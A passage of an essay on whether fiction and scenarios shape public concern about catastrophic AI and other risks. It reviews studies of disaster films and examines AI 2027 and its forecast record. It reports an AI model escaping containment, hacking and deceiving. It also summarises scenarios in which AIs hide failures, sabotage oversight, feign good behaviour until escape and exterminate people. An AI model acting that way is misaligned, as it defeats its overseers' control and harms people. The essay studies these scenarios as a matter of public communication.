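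Their strategy assumes that people who become active over jobs and children will demand rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Some rules, such as requirements to test models before release, might do both. But a law that keeps chatbots away from children would do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a much more capable system, and once it passed, the public might consider the matter settled.

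A more recent study suggests that campaigners do not have to choose. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a message. In July, the script moved from present problems to catastrophic ones. It supported the catastrophic ones with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

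Before the August sessions, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and used deception. The researchers replaced the three executives with a simple account of this incident, and participants no longer saw catastrophic risk as implausible scaremongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

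Participants then began to mention films and series, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*, partly because the researchers openly said in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. But the films had been available to these people for years without making the danger believable. A true story made it believable, and the films then gave people a way to talk about it.

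Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so this result is promising but doesn't measure the effect of the account itself. It does suggest that the contrast between story and argument is too simple. The account of the incident gave listeners good reason to change their minds about what AI systems can do, because it was evidence as well as a story. A novel that invented the same escape would not give readers that evidence.

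### The comparison still missing

Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, has come closest to testing an invented story about AI catastrophe against arguments for taking the risk seriously. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts, 25 people to each, and then asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophic AI risk. The answers ran from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

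| Text | Average change in concern | "Much more concerned" | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 36% | 4 min 11 s |
| Opinions of worried experts | 1.52 | 24% | 1 min 37 s |
| Analogy with an eight-year-old who has to hire adults to run a company | 1.36 | 8% | 3 min 11 s |
| Argument that AI takes goals literally and seeks power to achieve them | 1.24 | 16% | 3 min 5 s |

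The story did best and also won the most support for regulation. It beat the average of the other three texts by nearly half an SD, which would be impressive if real. But the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and a study would need about 200 participants to detect differences of this size reliably. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Participants also had to judge for themselves how much they had changed, which people do badly, and no control group read an unrelated text. The story took longest to read, so its advantage may have come from the extra time. The texts also made different cases, since only the story was about a gradual loss of control.

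Georgiadis called for research on narratives after the first Existential Risk Observatory study. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which would present the same AI catastrophe to some people as a story and to others as an argument, then question them again months later. Both texts would need to include the same causes and warning signs and be about the same length. A third group would read something unrelated, and a fourth could read the story with a note listing the parts its author invented.

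A researcher needs about 400 readers for each text, or 1,600 for all four, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two texts. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 online participants, and at that rate 1,600 would cost about $2,500. Longer texts and a second survey would cost more, and some participants would not return for the second survey, but many psychology departments could still afford the experiment.

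The follow-up matters because an immediate survey may miss a story's lasting effect. In the product-review experiment by Graeber and colleagues, the stories' advantage was that their influence faded slowly. The researcher would also have to ask about assent and concern separately. If people need stories, both groups might give similar probabilities of catastrophe after six months, but those who read the story should remember having worried about it more often. The researcher could also ask what would make participants think that an AI system was slipping out of control, since readers who could name only events from the plot would have learned little beyond the story itself.

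## What films about nuclear war, climate and disease changed

Nobody has followed the audience of an AI film for months to see whether their worry lasted. Researchers came closer with older dangers when they questioned people before and after two famous disaster films, one about nuclear war and one about the climate. They later ran experiments with climate stories. Journalists and officials have also recorded several cases in which a film apparently affected a president or a minister.

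### One evening in November 1983

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. A farming family prepares for a wedding, a surgeon goes to work, the missiles fall, and many who survive the blast die slowly of radiation. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, while *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million, a third of the American population at the time.

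Both sides in the argument over nuclear weapons expected the film to change minds. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties and sent out discussion guides. The publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". Doctors in one antinuclear group cleared the next day's appointments to help distraught viewers, but the telephone hotlines received few calls.

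Views on policy changed little. According to Overpeck, a George Washington University poll found that support for a nuclear freeze was the same before and after the broadcast. Another poll found that after watching, more people supported President Ronald Reagan's nuclear policy and thought a nuclear war less likely.

Even a powerful film might not have changed these figures, for several reasons. As many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982, so there were few left to persuade. Hardly anyone doubted that nuclear war would be terrible. Americans disagreed about whether a large arsenal made such a war more or less likely, and scenes of the aftermath have little bearing on that. A news programme interviewed two families about the film. The Bartons, who wanted a freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people, and the Levys, who believed in deterrence, called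 it propaganda. Straight after the film, ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who told viewers that American policy was already based on preventing such a war, so the polls measured the combined effect of the film and the government's reply.

People's feelings seem to have changed more than their views about policy. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, nuclear war was a more prominent issue for people. They rated their chances of surviving one lower, and fewer wanted to survive it. They felt less able to help prevent a war, yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This combination fits poorly with Witte's model of fear and denial. In 1985, the political scientists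 Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman had also found that the film affected attention and worry more than views about policy.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around the film, which newspapers and talk shows covered for weeks. But two days after the broadcast, the West German parliament voted to accept new American missiles, and the next day the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva. If many of the second interviews took place after that, the survey cannot separate the film's effects from those of the other events. The longer trend was in the opposite direction. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, reports that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared.

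There is little evidence about which effects lasted. Six months later, one of a group of high-school students in New York and Chicago said that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their first vote that autumn, and that the film had something to do with it. Another said that he and his friends had discussed the film for a few days, grown tired of it and decided it was a flop. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states that November. Voters had plenty of other reasons to choose him, but the result hardly suggests that the film had turned them against his arms policy.

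### The climate film that made the danger seem less likely

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), which is unrelated to *The Day After*, global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic, a giant wave floods Manhattan, and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. The current exists and some scientists worry about it, but the film-makers invented the speed of the changes and the sudden ice age.

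Three teams studied the audience of the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Anthony Leiserowitz ran national surveys in the United States. He published them as *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) and described them again in a later essay, *The Day After Tomorrow*. Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned cinema-goers in the English city of Norwich for *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006). Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz did the same in six German cities for *Double Impact* (2004).

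| | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | People who saw the film against people who did not | 301 people, just before and just after the film | 1,118 people, just before and just after the film |
| Concern | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of others | Rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a 5-point scale | No change in how afraid people were |
| Likelihood | Over 80% of viewers expected more extreme weather, 72% of others | Climate change in one's own lifetime: fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an 8-point scale | Share calling climate change "very probable": fell from 42% to 26% |
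| Follow-up | National survey after four months | 11 people in discussion groups after a month | 101 people by telephone after about four weeks |

Leiserowitz concludes from the American figures that a film can have social impact "at scale", but the national effect looks modest. About a tenth of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the whole difference of 11 percentage points, it raised concern in the country as a whole by only about one point. It may well have caused only part of the difference. Leiserowitz adjusted for politics and demographics, but people who already cared about the climate had more reason to see the film. His essay does not report what the four-month survey found.

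In the American surveys, viewers and non-viewers alike were more likely to call themselves concerned about global warming than to worry about it actively. Leiserowitz thought this helped explain why Americans told pollsters that global warming was a serious problem but ranked it low among national issues, much as The Argument's voters did with AI.

Viewers' choice to see the film cannot explain the European results, because the same people answered before and after. Concern rose by about 0.2 SD in Norwich, a small effect. Neither study had a control group, but viewers who wanted to please the researchers should have rated climate change as more likely after the film, and in both countries the ratings fell.

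Reusswig and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that German viewers thought of climate change as slow warming, melting ice and distant victims, and became a little less sure of it because they didn't know how much of the film's sudden freeze in New York to believe. In Norwich, one viewer said the film was so much of a fairy tale that its point was lost. Another complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". That complaint is a reason to tell audiences which parts the writers made up.

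This finding fits poorly with the availability heuristic. The audience had just watched two hours of vivid images of a climate disaster, yet the danger seemed less probable to them afterwards. Perhaps a vivid picture makes a danger seem more likely only when people accept it as a picture of that danger. Someone who leaves a film about robot soldiers thinking "that will never happen" might then judge every kind of AI takeover less likely, including kinds the film never showed.

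The German shift was milder than it looks, however. Most people who changed their answer moved only from "very probable" to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9% to 11%. Viewers also became more hopeful that people could still prevent it. In Norwich, 44% said they would try to do more about it.

A month later that resolve had weakened. Members of the Norwich discussion groups said that daily life had soon distracted them from the subject, although one was recycling more. The doubt may have lasted longer. Of 99 Germans surveyed three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it and 33 about four weeks later. These groups are far too small to prove that the doubts a far-fetched film raises last longer than the urgency it creates, but anyone planning an AI film for the public good should consider the possibility.

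Records of what people did, rather than what they said they would do, are rare. Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz examined traffic to six websites about global warming and found that it rose from 10 days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* until 19 days after, roughly as long as the advertising and press coverage lasted. Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* adds that American viewers were more likely to say their next car would be fuel-efficient, but nobody checked what they bought.

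### How long a climate story lasts

*Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on climate fiction with a delayed follow-up. The participants were Americans who were concerned or cautious about global warming, so the results offer little evidence about people who reject the idea. Some read "The Tamarisk Hunter", Paolo Bacigalupi's grim story of the future, and others read "In-Flight Entertainment", Helen Simpson's realistic story about denying and avoiding the problem.

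According to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*, either story made readers more worried about global warming and more likely to think it would harm them personally. Readers who felt absorbed in the story or identified with its characters tended to change more. A month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. A small effect may have gone undetected, but a single short story clearly had no large, lasting effect.

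Television may do slightly better, or the difference may come from when the researchers questioned people. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports a randomised trial of 1,014 participants, some of whom watched an episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary* about climate change. The researchers questioned them before the episode, straight after it, after three to five days and after seven to ten. The changes in belief and attitude shrank over time, but many remained at the end.

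*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* describes a British experiment in which researchers measured the donations as well as the opinions of 1,085 adults. Some participants read, heard or watched a story about a person who acts to protect the environment, while others read scientific information or an unrelated story. The main result was that the videos could increase donations. A real donation is better evidence than a stated intention, although donating during an online survey is much easier than changing a habit.

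So one story can affect people for a week or more, but much of the effect is gone after a month. Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues expect novels to have a larger effect than short stories, and think a message needs repetition to stick. Films have repeatedly shown dangerous machines for forty years, mostly as killer robots. An experiment with a single story won't capture whatever effect that repetition has had.

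The kind of feeling may matter as much as how long it lasts. *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) surveyed readers of climate novels and found that many associated climate change with intensely negative emotions afterwards, which could discourage them from acting. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* reports that worry was the strongest single predictor of support for climate policy, and that fear predicted nothing extra once the researchers accounted for worry. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* seems to contradict this, since people who felt more fear were more supportive, but it asked how people felt at that moment in general, not about global warming. It also found that none of the ten emotions it measured predicted action. These last two studies are correlational, and neither involved fiction.

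In the Netflix satire *Don't Look Up* (2021), politicians and journalists dismiss warnings about an approaching comet, which the filmmakers meant to stand for climate change. Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 people a few months after the film's release for their paper *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who had been deeply engaged with the film held stronger pro-environmental views.

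A climate campaign group's study, Marshall and Lu's *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, had a less encouraging result. Based on a national survey with over 2,700 responses, it reports that watching the film made Democrats 1% more supportive of immediate government action and independents 9% more supportive, but Republicans 15% less supportive. Both surveys' findings could be true if few of the Republicans who watched the film became absorbed in it. Neither survey can show what the film caused, because people who share a satire's politics are more likely to enjoy it. The risk of alienating Republicans is still worth taking seriously, now that liberals and conservatives are drifting apart over AI.

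### Viewers in office

A film that changes one president's mind may matter more than one that slightly worries a hundred million people, but opinion polls would not detect that change. Advocates of fiction, such as Harms, rely on cases of this kind, which vary a good deal in quality.

At Camp David in June 1983, Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey answered a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers.

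The directive is a public document, but the evidence linking it to the film comes from people's later recollections. Specialists had also been working on the problem for years. The computer scientist Willis Ware, who advised the writers of *WarGames*, had warned of the same weakness in 1967, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. The film probably led a president to ask a question about hackers that experts had long wanted somebody powerful to ask. Nothing in the directive reflects the other half of the plot, in which a computer nearly starts a war.

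Reagan's response to *The Day After* is better documented because he wrote it down at once. He saw the film on 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". He concluded in the same entry that the country must do all it can to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan kept insisting on new missiles in Europe and ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield.

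Reagan's tone towards the Soviet Union softened in a speech in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Some people give the film part of the credit for both. It may have contributed, but Reagan also attended a sobering Pentagon briefing on nuclear war plans in the same autumn that he saw the film, and nobody can now separate the effects of the two. According to a popular story, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram thanking him for his part in the treaty, but Meyer has said the telegram is a myth.

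Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, confirmed in a February 2021 radio interview that *Contagion* (2011) had influenced his thinking about vaccines. In the film, scientists develop a vaccine against a lethal virus, and people then fight over who gets it first. Hancock said he had learned from it that the greatest pressure comes after a vaccine exists, and that he had insisted on buying enough for every adult. He added that the film was not his only source of advice.

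Hancock was speaking when the vaccination campaign was going well and he could claim credit for it. The government's announcement of May 2020 describes a single order of 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine, with up to 30 million by September, but many retellings say the film made him order 100 million doses instead of 30 million. Hancock may well have pushed for more because of the film, but a government taskforce had started work on securing vaccines that April, and Britain would have been buying them early anyway.

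The case that concerns AI is the weakest. When President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the two of them had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Early in the film the Entity, the rogue AI that returns in the 2025 sequel, sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. But Biden had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May, two months before the film's release, and had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. The order would almost certainly have come anyway. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. (Vice-President JD Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*, but that is a scenario.)

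Officials can also draw lessons from a film that its makers never intended. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States should do "if our competitors go to Terminators". *The Terminator* is about people who lose control of a weapon they built, whereas Work was worried that somebody else would build it first. Reynolds argues that such talk can speed up an arms race and draw attention away from less dramatic uses of AI, such as choosing targets from masses of data. The quotations show how officials talk, but Work might have worried about Chinese and Russian weapons just as much without the film.

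Viewers of *WarGames* and *Contagion* could turn to experts who largely agreed about the problem and knew what to do next. No AI film has that advantage yet. A president who watched a film about superintelligence and asked whether it could really happen would get very different answers from Evan Hubinger and Sandra Wachter, and even Hubinger could not offer a ready plan.

### Fear beyond the facts

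A film that makes people feel a danger can also make them fear it too much. Nuclear power is the usual example. *The China Syndrome* (1979), a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station, opened less than two weeks before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear rise in illness from it. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades afterwards. (The film also gave an ABC executive the idea for *The Day After*.)

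Orders for reactors had already dried up by the end of 1978, too early for *The China Syndrome* to have been the cause. The main reasons were rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. Public fear of nuclear power also predated the film. In the late 1970s Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, in rankings collected before the film's release. Experts put it twentieth. Earlier fiction, the memory of Hiroshima and distrust of the industry may all have contributed to the fear, but no study seems to have measured how much each did.

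Too much fear can do harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began to close its nuclear power stations and burned more coal in their place. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. However, Germany was reacting to a real accident rather than a film.

The best direct evidence that a film can spread unwarranted fear comes from a study in Norwich by Lowe and colleagues. After seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*, people were more concerned about radioactive waste, which plays no part in the story. They were also more concerned about the loss of species, but their concern about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetically modified food did not change significantly. The fear apparently spread only to dangers that people think of as environmental. A frightening film about superintelligence might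 similarly make its audience more nervous about medical software or self-driving cars.

Researchers can compare people's fear of radiation with how many people radiation has made ill and conclude that the fear is too high, but they have no such count for catastrophic AI risk.

### What the audience already knew

Viewers of *The Day After* in 1983 knew that nuclear bombs existed. They had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and some had practised hiding under their school desks. Reagan said publicly that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". It only had to make people feel a danger they already believed in, and it apparently did so for a while.

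The audience for AI films now resembles the audience for nuclear war films in one respect. Most Americans now tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI, so a film need not start by persuading them that there is a danger. But they have no equivalent of Hiroshima to picture, so a film has to invent images of the danger as well as make viewers feel it, and viewers have no photographs to check those images against. That puts them closer to the Germans who watched New York freeze in *The Day After Tomorrow*. *Contagion* had an easier task, because everybody has been ill and its writer took advice from epidemiologists, so viewers could recognise most of what they saw.

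Opinions about AI are also less settled than opinions about the bomb were in 1983, after nearly forty years of debate. If Ashkinaze and colleagues are right that stories change attitudes more when people have not made up their minds, an AI film could change policy views more than *The Day After* did.

The antinuclear movement was far better prepared to use a film than campaigners against AI risk are. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York in June 1982, more than a year before *The Day After* was broadcast, and they had a simple demand that most of the country supported. These campaigners have no comparable following, and they disagree about what to ask for. Even on climate change, where the causes were well understood, viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich wanted to act but were unsure how. One said the BBC would have ended the film with a sentence telling people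 what they could do. The makers of an AI film would first have to agree on what to tell viewers.

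## Scenarios written to make AI risk concrete

Some people who worry about AI have written their own stories about its dangers. Like novelists, they want readers to feel the danger, but they also want readers to judge the story as a claim about the real future. It is hard to do both because every detail that helps readers picture the danger may also be wrong.

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons showed *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film of about eight minutes by the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. In the film, an executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a dummy's face and fires a small explosive charge into its forehead. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill senators and student activists. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technologies involved already exist.

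Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, replied in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that someone could build such a drone but that the massacre was far-fetched. He argued that governments would have to mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction and fail to find a defence, and that terrorists would have to get large numbers of them and coordinate a huge attack. Russell and three colleagues answered in the same magazine that arms makers would mass-produce the drones unless a treaty stopped them, and that the defences Scharre had in mind would not protect most people. Both sides agreed that the drone could be built but disagreed about manufacturers, defences and terrorists. The film shows all of this in the same realistic style, so viewers cannot tell which parts experts dispute.

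### The plot of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario about catastrophic AI risk. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published it online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work on governance at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for the leading American AI company. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster. A year later they can do nearly all the company's coding, and China steals the model. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

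Meanwhile, the AIs' goals drift from what OpenBrain intended. Early models flatter researchers and sometimes hide their failures, while later ones have goals of their own and seem to sabotage the research that could expose them. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. China is only a few months behind, and a committee of officials and company managers votes on whether to slow down. The story splits here, and readers choose which ending to follow.

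In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and officials come to rely on its advice. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs, neither of which serves its own side, arrange a treaty that puts a joint successor in charge. Robots build factories that build more robots. By 2030 the AIs can manage without people, and they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to a safer kind of AI that reasons in English, which people and simpler AIs can monitor. This gives the company enough time to produce an AI with the right aims, and humanity survives, although a few people may hold most of the power.

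The race ending avoids most of the faults critics find in films. The AIs do not hate anybody, the robots mostly build factories, and there is no war for survivors to win. People lose control gradually, by coming to depend on the machines.

### How the authors wrote it

According to *AI 2027*, its writers started from the present and repeatedly asked themselves "what would happen next", writing one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, several times. They got ideas from about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), that the work took five people more than half a year. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

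Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, when AI will reach certain abilities, how fast it will improve after that, what goals it might have, and how well companies can protect their models. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says many readers missed the supplements, although he thinks they turn a "cool story" into a researched contribution to the debate.

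The story depends less on the research than this suggests, as Lifland explained in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a long podcast interview. The authors built their forecast of computing power and their best guess about the AI's goals directly into the story. But they finished the forecasts of dates and speeds later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Those two supplements therefore mostly explain the authors' reasoning and had little effect on when events happen in the story. The story also doesn't mention that FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the supplement on dates, expected AI to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did to surpass human programmers.

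### Why Kokotajlo prefers a scenario

Kokotajlo agrees with much of Yudkowsky's 2007 complaint about fiction. He told Sun that most fiction is "dangerous to learn from" because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly. He says he and his colleagues were trying to predict the future and started without a particular lesson in mind.

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks scenarios have several advantages over arguments, one of which is that the writer learns from having to decide what happens next. While writing *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, he had to consider what chatbots would say when millions of people asked about the chatbots' feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull official answers and that users would then demand more personality. While writing another scenario at OpenAI, he realised that companies falling behind in a race would suddenly have a reason to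 call for safety rules. During one of the exercises for *AI 2027*, players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. These made a treaty easier to enforce, because each side could question the other's leaders every day. But the president also used them to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

Another advantage is that a scenario's predictions have dates, so they can be publicly proven wrong. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario correctly predicted American controls on exports of AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Because of these predictions, people were willing to listen to him four years later. He suspects that many experts avoid writing scenarios because they can't be criticised for a forecast they never made.

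Lifland told AXRP that another reason to write a scenario is that it feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument, and they are more likely to finish it. Harms makes nearly the same case for novels. The position of Lifland and his coauthors is a little awkward, because they say their goal is accuracy but also let Alexander, a gifted writer, rework the text to hold people's attention. Kokotajlo says Alexander changed only the style, but a gripping style can still make the same events seem more probable.

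### Likely steps and an unlikely story

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

An expert could agree that each of the ten steps is likely and still be right to put the odds at eight to one against all ten happening. The next table shows the result for other numbers of steps.

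| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Readers who judge a story by how well its steps fit together are likely to overlook that each added step makes the whole story less likely, which is the conjunction fallacy again. Kokotajlo, however, told Sun that the probability of this exact scenario is "extremely small".

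Lifland recalled on AXRP that the authors gave the particular goals they chose for the AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because nobody can predict such goals precisely. He also thought it less than 50% likely that AIs with the wrong goals would kill everyone, since sparing people would require very little of them. Many of his co-authors were close to 50%. If the second probability is 50% and independent of the first, these two details alone make the race ending at most 5% to 10% likely, before accounting for the theft, the treaty or the dates.

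This does not make the danger unlikely. If a story has an 11% chance and ends in catastrophe, the total risk could be from 11% to 100%, depending on how many of the other possible futures end the same way. If a third of them did, the total would be about 40%. Multiplying the steps gives an upper limit on the risk only if every route to catastrophe requires the same ten steps. For example, OpenBrain could lose control of the model even if China never steals it.

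A writer cannot solve the problem by choosing the likeliest event each time. Lifland asks us to imagine that something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will never include such an event. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one in three years is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67.

A cautious story leaves out wild events, even though some kind of wild event will probably happen. A writer who includes one has to invent its date and form, and both will almost certainly be wrong. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have had too few wild events, although each additional one would have given critics something else to call absurd.

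### The predictions so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project in February, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the project's own scenario. By August, the project's estimate was 70–90%. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the project had dropped some old predictions in between, including those for test scores in mid-2025.

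| Prediction | Outcome, in the authors' view |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns at a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Companies worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead among top American companies was 0–2 months |
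| Coding agents start to work like employees in 2025 | Fairly accurate |
| AI takes over much of the coding in early 2026 | "Very on-point" |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Public attention to AI grows | No rise in the survey they had chosen |

This is a good record for such specific claims, and much better than Ali Farhadi's assessment at the time suggested. Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence", in a column that The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The column also said that AI tools could barely order a burrito.

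Some of the scoring depends on debatable choices. One measure is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on it almost exactly matched a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but was only two-thirds as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained a mistake. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, lagged furthest behind. The authors replied that this was mostly because they now think they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. The criticism still matters because the whole plot depends on AI accelerating its own development.

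*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls public attention the forecasters' biggest error. They were good at predicting the technology but apparently worse at predicting how strongly people would feel about it. They had expected more people to become concerned about AI than the survey found, although they feel that AI has become a much bigger subject over the past year. One reader commented that they trusted the survey more than the forecasters' impression, because people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and that most of the public never heard about the Hugging Face incident or dismissed it as hype. The scenario also has 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026, while the London march in February that PauseAI called the largest of its kind drew about 300.

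The successes are also little evidence for the frightening part of the story, since a forecast could be right about OpenBrain's revenue and still be wrong about its AI's goals. AI 2027 describes its predictions up to the end of 2026 as mostly extending existing trends, and those for later years as much less certain. The superintelligence that secretly works for itself, the treaty between two disloyal AIs and the biological attack all come in those later years.

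### What the title did

In the scenario, AI surpasses people in 2027, but the authors disagreed about the date even at publication. The next table gives the two lead authors' median forecasts, the dates by which each thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

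| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When they began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By the time they published, it had moved to 2028, but the authors still considered 2027 the most likely year. The most likely year can come well before the median. If the chance of AGI arriving is 20% in 2027 and somewhat lower in each of the following years, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably arrive later.

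In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. He and his co-authors complained that the reports treated 2027 as a confident prediction and compared their old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The complaint was fair, but they had helped create the confusion. Lifland told AXRP that the title led many people to focus on the year. In the *New York Times* column, Kokotajlo had said AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", which sounds more like a prediction than one possibility among many. They added a clarification to the website in November 2025, seven months after most people had read the scenario.

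Their forecast dates have since become earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and his co-authors shortened their estimates slightly again in August. His median for AGI was then less than two and a half years away, and within about a year of his median when *AI 2027* came out. Newspapers covered the delay much more than its reversal.

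### A story that is not a forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also has a scenario in the middle, but it gives no dates. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and lets it think overnight on an enormous number of chips. Sable works out that its makers will change it if they notice what it wants, so it behaves well until it can escape. It steals money, recruits people who do not know who they are working for, and eventually releases a disease that causes cancers. Survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour, and in the end the machines no longer need them.

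Yudkowsky had spent years warning people not to reason from stories, and he and Soares tell readers that real events would differ from their scenario. They compare it to a chess game between a beginner and a champion, where the winner is easy to predict even though the moves are not. In the same way, they think Sable's methods are hard to predict but the extinction that follows is easy to predict.

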